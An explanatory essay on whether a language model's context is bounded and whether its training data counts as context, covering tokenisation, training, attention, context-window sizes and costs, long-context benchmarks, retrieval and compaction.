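# Whether a language model's context is bounded, and whether its training data is part of it

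## What a language model receives when someone asks it a question

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes some text, computes how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models, and the answer a user gets is the model's continuation of a text that contains the question.

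A user might ask a language model, "Why did the Berlin Wall fall in 1987?" The Wall fell on 9 November 1989, but nothing in the question indicates that the year is wrong. The model may accept the date and explain it, or it may reply that the Wall fell in 1989. If it gives the correct year and nothing else in the input supplied it, the year came from the training data, the trillions of words of text from which the developer made the model. The answer therefore depends on both the user's question and training data that the user never sees.

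### Tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. Developers usually draw up the list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbours. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) shows the procedure on the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede, which has three symbols instead of eight. On real text, this procedure gives common words their own tokens and leaves rare ones in pieces. The list for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's model card.

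*Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) compares how tokenisers split dates. The tokenisers of Llama 3 and GPT-4o split runs of digits into pieces of up to three digits, OLMo's into pairs, and Qwen's and Gemma's into single digits. So 1987 becomes 198 and 7, 19 and 87, or four separate digits. Under each rule, the mistaken year in the question differs from the right one by one token. Heavy fragmentation was associated with a loss of up to 10 points of accuracy on uncommon dates, although larger models reassembled the pieces earlier in their processing.

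### Weights and training

For every token on its list, the model computes the probability that this token comes next. The computation runs on the weights, a great many numbers (billions, in most current models) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The Greek letter θ stands for all of them together. The probability of a whole text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is then a product with one factor for each token:

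$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The vertical bar means "given": each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Training looks for weights that make real text probable. Write $D$ for the training data. The standard objective, in the form that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) gives it, is to minimise the expected negative logarithm of these probabilities over $D$:

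$$\theta(D)\approx\arg\min_{\theta}\;-\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{i}\log P_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The logarithm acts as a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The sign is ≈ because training finds only an approximate minimum.

Suppose $D$ contains the sentence "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989". If the tokeniser splits digits into groups of three, training on this sentence includes predicting 9 after "The Berlin Wall fell in November 198". When the weights give 9 a low probability, the penalty is high, and the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. One sentence changes the weights very little, but the date appears in a great many documents. $D$ presumably also contains many sentences that mention the Wall alongside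 1987, because Ronald Reagan gave his "Tear down this wall!" speech in Berlin that year. The weights settle where the total penalty over all such sentences is low, which requires distinguishing the year of the speech from the year of the fall.

Baptista and colleagues put the training data of the Llama 3 models at about 15 trillion tokens. After training, the developer normally leaves the weights unchanged and does not include the texts with the model. A model that answers from its weights does not search $D$. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, Willison (2024) describes language models as stateless functions that take in text and return a continuation, with each new conversation starting from the same weights as the last. He quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that tens of thousands of identical servers load one model file that never changes.

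### Base models and post-training

The first and longest phase of training, on next-token prediction alone, yields a base model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Because it is completing a web page, it starts with George W. Bush and goes on to the governor of Florida, then John McCain, an executive order, a gambling law and some remarks on the calendar of 2009. Given the Berlin Wall question, a base model might well produce a second exam question, since lists of exam questions are common.

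Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further next-token training, with the same penalty as before, on a much smaller set of texts in which questions get proper answers. Reinforcement learning follows. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score $r$, and the training program adjusts the first model's weights to raise the score of its responses. Developers have since added a variant for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained in all these ways, completes Lambert's sentence with the fact that Bush was president in 2006 and the dates of his two terms.

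Both models produced the right president. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in the first phase and that post-training only selects a format. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general claim, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to reason at length, which also raises its scores on other reasoning tests. He agrees, though, that light post-training mostly brings out what is already there. The split of computation between the first phase and post-training is also changing. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for the first phase of its base model. Lambert reports that post-training has grown a great deal since.

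For the date of the Berlin Wall the first phase is the likelier source, while the habit of correcting a user instead of playing along could owe much to the second. So $D$ has to cover everything that shaped the weights: web pages and books, but also demonstrations written for the purpose, human comparisons, and texts that the model itself generated during reinforcement learning. The later stages do not wipe out the earlier ones. The objective for learning from human preferences, as Baptista and colleagues write it, is to minimise

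$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,[r]+\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, the one that earlier training produced, and the number β sets the price of moving.

### The subscript and the condition

All of this fits into one expression:

$$P_{\theta(D)}(\text{next token}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

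A language model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The prompt is the condition, and it contains all the tokens the model receives for that answer. The training data $D$ affects the answer through $\theta$, because training on $D$ determined the parameters, and they determine how the model responds to any prompt.

Changing either the weights or the prompt can change the answer. Lambert's example changes the weights and keeps the prompt the same. Boaz Barak, in *Memento and Large Language Models*, did the reverse in early 2023. He asked ChatGPT to prove that there are only finitely many prime numbers, which is false, and it produced several paragraphs of bad argument. He then put summaries of three web pages about prime numbers before the same request. ChatGPT declined, and credited Euclid with the proof that there are infinitely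 many primes. Euclid's theorem is in countless textbooks and was almost certainly in the training data already. Training on it had not been enough to stop the bad argument, but adding the summaries to the prompt was. This single exchange with an old model proves little about models in general, but it is a clear case of the same fact having different effects in training and in the prompt.

The probability of the next token can validly be written as $P(\text{next token}\mid\text{prompt},D)$, which conditions on the training data $D$ as well as the prompt. People who hold that the training data is in effect part of every prompt are proposing this, and they can justify it because the answer depends on both. Their opponents can reply that the model receives the prompt token by token, but receives $D$ only as a fixed quantity of numbers, computed once, from which nobody can in general recover the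 original texts. The two sides disagree about whether this difference matters.

### One question on its way through a chat product

The user's eight-word question about the Wall is usually only part of the prompt. OpenAI (2025) has published the input format for gpt-oss. It begins with a system message, which states what the model is, where its training data ends (June 2024), today's date, how much reasoning to do and which built-in tools are available. Next comes a message from the application's developer, with instructions and descriptions of any other functions the model may call. Any earlier turns of the conversation follow, then the user's question, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Software turns all of this into a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark where each message begins and who is speaking.

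The hidden part can run to several thousand words, as it does in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), and all of them come before the user's first word. One passage says that Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. These events came after the end of Claude Opus 5's training data, so the prompt adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The model's weights don't contain this information. The prompt doesn't mention the Berlin Wall, however, so the model has to get the year it fell, 1989, from its weights unless it has another source.

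Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the company's products also insert notes from earlier conversations, and that the model can start a search before it answers. If it searches for the fall of the Wall, the results, including "9 November 1989", go into the row of tokens, and the model can copy the date. A user who reads only the final answer cannot tell where the date came from. When the user asks a follow-up question, the product sends the whole row again with the new words at the end.

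To generate a response, the model computes a probability for each token on its list, and the software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The chosen token is added to the end of the row, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that means stop. Many current models first write a passage of reasoning, which the product may hide from the user. In OpenAI's format, that passage is part of the row while the answer is in progress and is normally dropped before the next turn.

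Suppose the model writes, in its reasoning or in its first sentence, that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Until then, the date was available only through the parameters θ. Once written, it is part of the row of tokens, and every later token depends on it in the same way as on the user's words.

### Attention

Nearly all current models combine the tokens of the row by a mechanism called attention. The model represents each token $i$ as a list of numbers, a vector $h_i$. Three matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, which are part of the weights, turn that vector into a query $q_i=Qh_i$, a key $k_i=Kh_i$ and a value $v_i=Vh_i$. At position $m$ the model compares the query with the key of every token up to that point, and takes an average of the values in which the best matches count most:

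$$\text{output}_m=\sum_{i\le m}a_{mi}\,v_i,\qquad a_{mi}=\frac{\exp(q_m\cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j\le m}\exp(q_m\cdot k_j)}.$$

If only two tokens are in play and their comparisons come to 2 and 0, the first gets 88 per cent of the total and the second 12. At the last digit of 1987, the query might match the keys of "Wall" and "fall", so that the result combines the year with the event. The model adds this output to $h_m$ and passes the sum through a small network with weight matrices of its own, which handles each position separately. A model stacks dozens of such blocks, and the vector at the end of the row finally yields the probabilities for the next token. (Practical versions add scaling factors and information about word order.)

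The prompt and the training data enter the formula in different ways. The prompt supplies the vectors, so each additional token adds one key and one value, and the sum gets longer. Training supplies the matrices, which, as Baptista and colleagues point out, do not depend on the length of the input.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use at once, and it differs from model to model. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and distinguishes it from the model's training data. By that definition, the year 1989 was outside the context when the user pressed enter, but it may still determine the answer. This raises the questions of whether a language model's context is bounded and whether it includes the training data.

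## Narrow and wide meanings of "context"

People who write about language models use "context" in several ways, and whether a model's context includes its training data depends partly on which meaning is intended. The narrow context is the tokens in the context window when the model produces the next token. The wide context also includes the training data that shaped the weights. In the Berlin Wall example, the user's question and the product's hidden instructions belong to both, while a November 1989 newspaper report in the training data belongs only to the wide context.

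### Tokens in the window

Engineers usually mean the narrow context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) uses the word this way and mostly gives advice on choosing the tokens well. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can keep a list of file paths and open a file only when the task requires it. By this definition, a file on disk becomes context only when the tool reads it into the prompt, and it stops being context if the software later clears it to save room.

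This definition has the advantage of a clear boundary. An engineer can count the tokens, change them and run the request again, but can't do any of this with the training data if another company built the model.

Computer scientists have also defined context more broadly. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) draws on Anind Dey's 2001 definition of context as "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of an entity". The entity could be the user, the program, or any person, place or object relevant to their interaction. *Context Engineering 2.0* treats today's narrower focus on things like chat history as a step backward. Anthropic's article itself uses a broader sense when it warns against prompts that "falsely assume shared context", meaning background that the writer assumes and the model lacks.

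Dey's definition doesn't clearly favour the wide context, though. The date when a model's training data ends is information about the program's situation, so it counts as context, but the trillions of tokens in that data are mostly about other things.

### Text and situation

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Durt (2025) uses a distinction from linguistics. Co-text is the text around a word. Context is the co-text plus the situation in which people use the word, including who is speaking and why. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and often only the situation shows which is meant. The meaning of the question about the Wall also depends on the situation. A pupil who has misremembered the year, a teacher checking whether a chatbot notices the mistake and a novelist plotting an alternative history could all type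 the same eight words and want different answers.

Durt holds that a model can access any of this only through text: "For LLMs, there is nothing outside of co-text." In his view, a camera would not help, because its signals would reach the model as more data related to other data. He defends the position against the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who points out that someone who has never heard a shehnai learns something when told it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that meaning lies in connections between words, and that models learn meaning too. Durt replies that the definition helps only someone who already knows what some of its words mean. A reader who knows no Chinese could learn every relation between the characters in a Chinese book and still understand very little of it.

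The point about the camera may also apply to people. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that at the level of description where a model only predicts tokens, a person only predicts sense data. Durt could answer that people find things and other people's behaviour meaningful before they learn any words. But he also concedes that processing co-text can make up for much of the missing context, because the patterns in a training corpus come from people using words in real situations.

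Durt's definition of co-text covers the text around a word in either a prompt or a corpus, but that text surrounds a particular occurrence of the word. The co-text of "Wall" in the user's question is the other seven words and whatever else is in the prompt, while its co-text in the 1989 newspaper report is the rest of that report. The definition makes the prompt and the training data the same kind of material, which seems to favour the wide context, but someone can accept that training consists entirely of co-text and still deny that the report is part of the co-text of this question.

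### The corpus as an unstated part of the question

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, leads more directly to the wide meaning of "context". Shanahan says that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the vast public corpus of English text, rather than asking about the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, and "the Shire" is a good answer when the words are "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". The model does the same thing in both cases, although one answer is a fact about the world and the other is a fact about a novel.

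On this reading, every prompt is only part of a question, and the corpus is the unstated part. With a different corpus, the same prompt could have a different correct continuation. Shanahan wanted to discourage people from treating models as human, and he does not call the corpus context. Still, his paraphrase comes close to putting $P(\text{next token}\mid\text{prompt},D)$ into words, the formula that conditions on the training data $D$ as well as the prompt.

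The corpus need not contain the prompt or anything like a ready answer. Shanahan gives the example of a prompt with the lines "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", followed by "crick, crack ->". The likely continuation is "cruck". To produce it, the model needs both the particular pattern in the prompt and training on many texts in which a series of items follows one pattern.

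Post-training makes the unstated half harder to specify. Shanahan imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity. After reinforcement learning with raters who prefer neutral answers, it might write "a well-known politician". Shanahan therefore asks instead which likely words users and raters would most approve of. He adds that one can think of the new model as a base model whose larger training corpus includes enough text from the raters to outweigh the less popular continuations.

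Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that such training changes what a model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers reworked it for children, adding colours and moulds. WD-40 is still a water displacer, though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers have not reworked it for that purpose. They liken language models to Play-Doh, since developers retrain the models to answer questions and give advice. They also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is bad at telling people how to whisk an egg.

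This is a fair objection to the word "just", but the baseball example supports Shanahan's reading more than it weakens it. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the two models had different training data. Shanahan replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he was writing about how to use words such as "belief", and had never meant "just" as a verdict on what models are. He thinks such words need fewer caveats as developers add images, tools and eventually bodies to the bare model.

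A chess example is harder to answer. Garrin McGoldrick, quoted by the blogger (not the philosopher) Stephen Downes, compares two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move most likely to win, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. McGoldrick writes that calling the second program a next-move predictor "would be strange". Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is similar. For such tasks, "how would text like the corpus go on?" is a poor paraphrase of the prompt, and "which continuation would training have rewarded?" is closer. The answer still depends on training, but that training includes a system of rewards, which is hard to picture as text placed in front of the prompt.

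### What the task depends on

Some answers depend on facts that are in neither the prompt nor the training data. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes GeneGPT, an early system that connected a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin therefore distinguishes three kinds of memory: the weights, the context window, and external stores such as files, databases and saved notes. A product copies selected items from these stores into the prompt.

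Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, builds a framework around the gap between such stores and the prompt. Deployment state, $x$, is everything outside the model that could inform the task, such as the current version of a program or a user's history. Model-visible context, $c$, is the finite input that the model receives. Software turns one into the other:

$$c=I(x;B_c),\qquad d\sim P_\theta(d\mid c).$$

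Here $I$ is the process of fetching, converting and selecting material, $B_c$ is the budget for it, and $d$ is the model's decision, which may be a token, an answer or an action.

Qiu lists four ways this can fail, and a chatbot that searches the web about the Berlin Wall could fail in any of them. If the search tool is down, the date is unavailable. If the software summarises a good page as "the Wall fell in the late 1980s", the exact date is lost. A ranking program might leave the right page out of the prompt. Or the date might reach the model intact, and the model might still explain why the Wall fell in 1987. Someone who sees only the wrong answer cannot tell which failure caused it, and a larger context window would fix at most the ranking failure. This is the best reason for keeping deployment state and visible context separate.

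The framework's weakness is that deployment state has no natural boundary. Almost anything could inform a decision, so Qiu asks researchers to declare the task, the model and a baseline before they measure how much a piece of context helps. *Context Scaling* is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own. Qiu says the case for studying context separately would be weak if better context brought no gain with the model and its computing time held fixed.

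Qiu uses "context" in the narrow sense, since training has a separate budget. But the two budgets interact. Retrieving the date of the Wall's fall is very useful to a model that doesn't know it, but adds almost nothing for one that does. A developer can also put the log of a finished task into either a later prompt or the next round of training.

### Four tests

The anthropologist Nick Seaver, whom *Context Collapse* (2026) quotes, remarks that "the nice thing about context is that everybody has it". He means that context isn't something a situation has more or less of, because people decide what counts as context. If he is right, the useful thing is to be explicit about the grounds for deciding. Four questions cover most of the grounds in this dispute:

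1. Would the answer change if the thing were different? (dependence)
2. Does it vary from one request to the next? (variation)
3. Can the model look up or quote a given part of it? (look-up)
4. Can someone remove it without retraining the model? (removal)

Whether training data is part of the context depends on which of these tests it passes and how many it must pass.

Dependence is the easiest to pass. In an example by the journalist Benj Edwards, which Willison quotes, GPT-3 usually continues "Mary had a" with "little lamb", probably because the rhyme occurs thousands of times in its training data. With "In the hospital" in front, it writes "baby" or "series of tests" instead. The added words clearly made a difference, and presumably the copies of the rhyme did too. Qiu gives a measure that works for a single item $i$ in the prompt:

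$$\Delta U_i=\mathbb{E}[U\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid c\setminus\{i\}].$$

$U$ is a score for the result, and $c\setminus\{i\}$ is the prompt with item $i$ removed or replaced. If a chatbot gives the right year in 90 per cent of runs with a web page in the prompt and 60 per cent without it, the page has a value of 0.3.

Duplicates complicate this. Suppose two pages both give the year, and the model answers correctly if it has at least one of them. Removing either page alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, although the answer depends on the pair. Qiu instead adds the items one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. The page added first contributes 1 and the other 0, so each averages one half. Training data has the same problem on a huge scale, because the date of the Wall's fall appears in so many documents that no single one is likely to matter. Dependence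 is also too broad a criterion, since answers depend on the temperature setting, which nobody calls context.

A case from Anthropic's tutorial on context shows how context can vary between requests. A user states a preference on Tuesday and the assistant saves a note, which the product inserts into a new conversation on Thursday. If the preference is for recipes in grams, the user gets grams on Thursday, while a neighbour who asks the same model the same question may get cups. The two requests differ in the note but use the same weights. Variation doesn't draw a sharp boundary, however, because a product's hidden instructions may be identical for millions of requests and are still in the window. The test therefore has to be whether something *can* vary between requests. Training data varies too, but only when the developer releases a new model.

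A tenant who pastes a lease into a chat and asks for the exact wording of clause 12 is relying on look-up, because the model can copy the clause from the prompt. Without the lease, the model could describe what such clauses usually say, but it almost certainly couldn't quote this one. Lin notes that models can reproduce famous passages and boilerplate from their training data word for word, though he describes the weights as a lossy compression of that data and most output as a recombination of patterns from many sources. Look-up from the prompt is also imperfect, since accuracy tends to fall as the prompt gets longer.

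A job applicant who mistakenly gives a chatbot last year's CV can remove it from the prompt by opening a new conversation, but also has to delete any note the product has saved about it. If the CV had been in the training data, a new conversation would make no difference. Lin makes a similar point about post-training. It alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not the removable filter people often imagine, with an untouched model underneath.

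People can also change those weights without retraining the model from scratch. DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download, refused many political questions or gave the Chinese government's line. Lin reports that outside groups reduced this behavior by further fine-tuning, or by finding and removing the weights most closely linked to it. Further fine-tuning is itself a kind of retraining, but editing the weights directly comes closer to passing the test. However, these groups removed a tendency to refuse, which is a different task from removing everything a model learned from one document.

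Even in the context window, information from a deleted text can remain. If the chatbot has already written a cover letter from the old CV and the applicant deletes only the CV, the letter stays in the conversation, and the next draft may repeat last year's job title.

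## How much text a model can read at once

A conversation can grow only until it fills the model's context window. Some models announced in 2026 have windows of ten million tokens or more, while others from a year earlier are limited to 200,000. Developers choose a window size by weighing computing time, memory and the length of the texts available for training.

### What sets the limit

Attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so reading a prompt of $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons. That is 500 billion for a million tokens, and the model repeats the comparisons many times in every layer. Doubling the prompt quadruples the number of comparisons, as Dotson (2026) explains in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model ...*. After reading the prompt, the model only has to compare each new token with the text so far, but the number of comparisons per token still grows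 with the length of that text.

In *You don't need long context* (2026), Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia measured how the size of the context window affects the price of an answer. They compared windows of 256,000 and 16,000 tokens on identical processors. With the larger window, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much for the model GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

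Memory is the other expense. A token's key and value don't change once the model has computed them, and every later token needs them, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) works out the size for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter Llama model, from 2023. It had 80 layers with 64 sets of attention matrices in each, and every set kept a key and a value of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number:

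$$80\times 64\times 2\times 128\times 2=2{,}621{,}440\ \text{bytes per token}.$$

A million tokens would have taken 2.6 terabytes, the memory of about 33 H100 processors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, needs 890 megabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. It needs less because it keeps fewer entries than there are tokens, shares them between layers and stores the numbers at lower precision. The memory for keys and values alone shrank by a factor of nearly 3,000. The 150,000 in the title also counts a table of attention scores that older software held in memory.

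The start-up Subquadratic instead tried to reduce the $n^2$ term. Its model SubQ Savant uses sparse attention, which selects some of the earlier tokens and skips the rest. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (Subquadratic, 2026) reports 575 times fewer operations per attention layer for a prompt of four million tokens, and says that Savant starts answering such a prompt after 45 seconds. A token that is skipped at a particular step contributes nothing directly to that step, even though it is inside the window.

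Even when attention takes little compute, a model has to learn to use distant tokens. The attention formula works for any length, but training covers only texts up to some length, and the model may behave unpredictably on longer ones. Manheim's *Context on Context* lists several changes in how models represent word order, including RoPE and YaRN, that made longer windows possible. Subquadratic trained Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens. A company that runs a model can also set a limit lower than the model's own to save money.

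### A finite number of prompts

A fixed window makes the number of possible prompts finite. Take a list of $T=100{,}000$ tokens and a window with $K=1{,}000{,}000$ places. Any token can stand in any place, so the number of full-length prompts is

$$T^K=(10^5)^{1{,}000{,}000}=10^{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

Prompts shorter than the full context window add only about 0.001% to the total number of possible prompts. Writing out that total at three digits per token would take more tokens than the window holds.

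Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones at about $T\,b^{K-1}$, where $b$ is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next at a typical point. If $b$ is 100, there are about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ meaningful prompts.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any model that generates text token by token, with a finite token list and a finite window, is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states. A Markov chain is a system that moves at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Here, the state is the text now in the window. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three places, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each possible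 text of one to three tokens. From 011, the model can go only to 110 or 111.

The training data determines the weights, which set the probabilities of moving between states, but it is not itself among the states. Zekri and colleagues count about $10^{9632}$ possible moves for GPT-3, which was trained on some 500 billion tokens. Training can therefore have covered only a negligible share of the moves, and the model has to generalize to the rest.

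They also proved that such a chain eventually settles into a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the starting prompt. The old tokens have dropped out of the window, but the weights still carry the influence of the training data. A tiny model with the 14 states above settled after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps.

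For a real model, the theorem guarantees very little. The speed it guarantees depends on $\varepsilon$, the smallest probability of getting from one full window of text to any other in $K$ steps. The probabilities of reaching the $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible windows add up to one, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $10^{-5{,}000{,}000}$. Also, a chat product normally stops generating text long before the user's question drops out of the window.

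### Models without a window

A recurrent model avoids the window altogether. It reads one token at a time and folds each into a state $s$ of fixed size:

$$s_t=f_\theta(s_{t-1},x_t).$$

The computation per token stays constant and the text can be any length, but the model can retain only a limited amount of information about it. A state of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ values, while $T$ token types allow $T^n$ different texts of $n$ tokens. Once $n\log_2 T$ exceeds $B$, at least two different texts must leave the model in the same state, and from then on it treats them identically. With 100,000 token types, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a state of a billion bits could distinguish all possible texts only up to about 60 million tokens. Real text is far more predictable, so it needs fewer bits per token, but a real model also doesn't use the bits of its state perfectly.

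Belcak and colleagues note that designs using constant compute per token keep appearing but have never fully replaced attention. Models that combine such designs with attention are common, though. Qwen 3.6 27B alternates three layers that have a fixed-size state with one layer of full attention. *10 Million Tokens of Input Context* describes another hybrid, ATLAS, which uses a trainable memory module built by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google to store and retrieve the content of the input.

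### Window sizes in late 2026

Leading models can now commonly read one million tokens at once, more than the roughly 750,000 in *War and Peace*. The cloud provider NEAR AI lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a one-million-token window, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry ...* (2026), and GPT 5.6 Sol accepts slightly more. Savant has a window of four million tokens. Mirendil (2026), a start-up that builds tools for AI research, reports a window of ten million for its model Fern, and SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports the same figure for Refiant's Protea.

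Training corpora are much larger than context windows. Developers mostly keep the corpus sizes of the most recent leading models secret, so the table uses the Llama 3 models' 15 trillion training tokens for comparison.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Windows needed to hold 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 75 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 15 million |
| SubQ Savant | 4 million | 3.75 million |
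| Protea | 10 million | 1.5 million |
| Fern 0.1 | 10 million | 1.5 million |

Even small experiments use corpora on this scale. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* compares two ways of training a model with 10 billion weights, and the ordinary run used 1.05 trillion tokens, about a million times what fits in a one-million-token window. At 45 seconds per full window, Savant would need more than five years to read 15 trillion tokens once, and it could hold at most four million of them at a time.

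Still, the gap between context windows and training data has narrowed. GPT-3's training data was roughly 240 million times the size of its window, which held about 2,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* considers a window of ten billion tokens, and a 15-trillion-token corpus would be only 1,500 times that size. Epoch AI sees such windows as a possible way for a model to keep learning after release. Mirendil similarly treats training and context as alternative sources of information. The company holds that more weights give a model more static knowledge, while a longer context lets it use more information about the task, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*.

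### How much of the window is usable

A model with a ten-million-token window accepts that much text but may not be able to use all of it, and a popular test overstates how well models do. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and ask for the fact it states. Chroma points out that models with near-perfect scores may be matching words between the question and the needle. For example, a question about the year the Berlin Wall fell is easy if the needle reads "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989". It is harder if one page says that the Wall fell in the same year Hungary opened its border, and the date of that opening appears three million tokens later.

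RULER is a broader test with thirteen tasks. Eight are variants of the needle test, and the others include following a variable through a series of changes and answering questions that combine several facts. Savant scores 92.6 per cent on it at four million tokens. That is impressive, but an average can hide a weakness, since a model that scored 100 on eleven tasks and only 52 on the two multi-step question sets would get the same result. Subquadratic also reports 84.5 per cent on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning across several documents, but these total only about 100,000 tokens on average, a fortieth of Savant's window. By late October, Mirendil had used RULER for a basic check of Fern and was still promising the full long-context results.

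Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson that the firms it works with typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even when the model accepts a million. Whedon is selling longer windows, so he has reason to call current ones underused, but price may be part of the reason firms stay below the limit. In March 2026, Willison noted that OpenAI charged more for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google for prompts above 200,000, while Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge.

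### Reading a little at a time

When there is more text than fits in the window, or more than the model uses well, software can choose what to include. In retrieval, a search program picks passages that seem relevant to the question and copies them into the prompt. Subquadratic objects that this risks discarding needed information before the model has processed it.

Belcak and colleagues let the model choose what to read. They stored long documents as files and gave the model ordinary search commands and a tool that reads at most 8,000 characters at a time. In one task, the model had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, using a grammar book of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence, found the line number and read the 36 lines around it. The search program scanned the whole book, but only the matching passages entered the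 context.

They compared this arrangement with a baseline that put everything into the prompt. On RULER, at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 found an average of 95.7 per cent of the required answers when it searched the files, compared with 62.5 per cent in the baseline. GPT 5.6 Sol found 96.4 per cent, up from 65.5. The Claude comparison is hardly fair, since that model's window, according to the paper, is 200,000 tokens, smaller than any of the inputs. On BABILong, which hides short facts in book text, some of the longest texts probably did not go into the baseline prompts whole. If the 550 questions were spread evenly over the five lengths, the 110 at a million tokens would need 110 million tokens by themselves, but GPT 5.6 Sol's entire baseline run used 69 million.

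Results on shorter inputs are better evidence. On AA-LCR, which fits in both models' windows, selective reading raised Claude's score from 65 to 84 per cent and GPT's from 82 to 83. But the selective reader also wrote far more before answering, about 3,000 tokens per question for Claude against fewer than 500 in the baseline, and the extra reasoning could account for some of the gain. On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, Claude wrote about the same amount with both methods and scored nearly the same, 68.0 and 67.6. However, extra writing can't explain every gain. On Counting-Stars, where the model must recover 32 numbers scattered through a text, Claude wrote less when it read selectively, yet its share of perfect answers rose from 65 to 81 per cent.

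### Compaction

A long conversation can fill the window even if every document in it is short. Compaction deals with this by replacing the conversation with a summary. In Belcak and colleagues' version, the model works normally until the text reaches a threshold, say 12,000 tokens. It then writes down what it will need, and the software starts a new conversation with only the original task and these notes. The notes that worked best were briefs for the remaining work, which included the current plan, the relevant files and an almost word-for-word copy of the task. Summaries of what had happened so far did worse.

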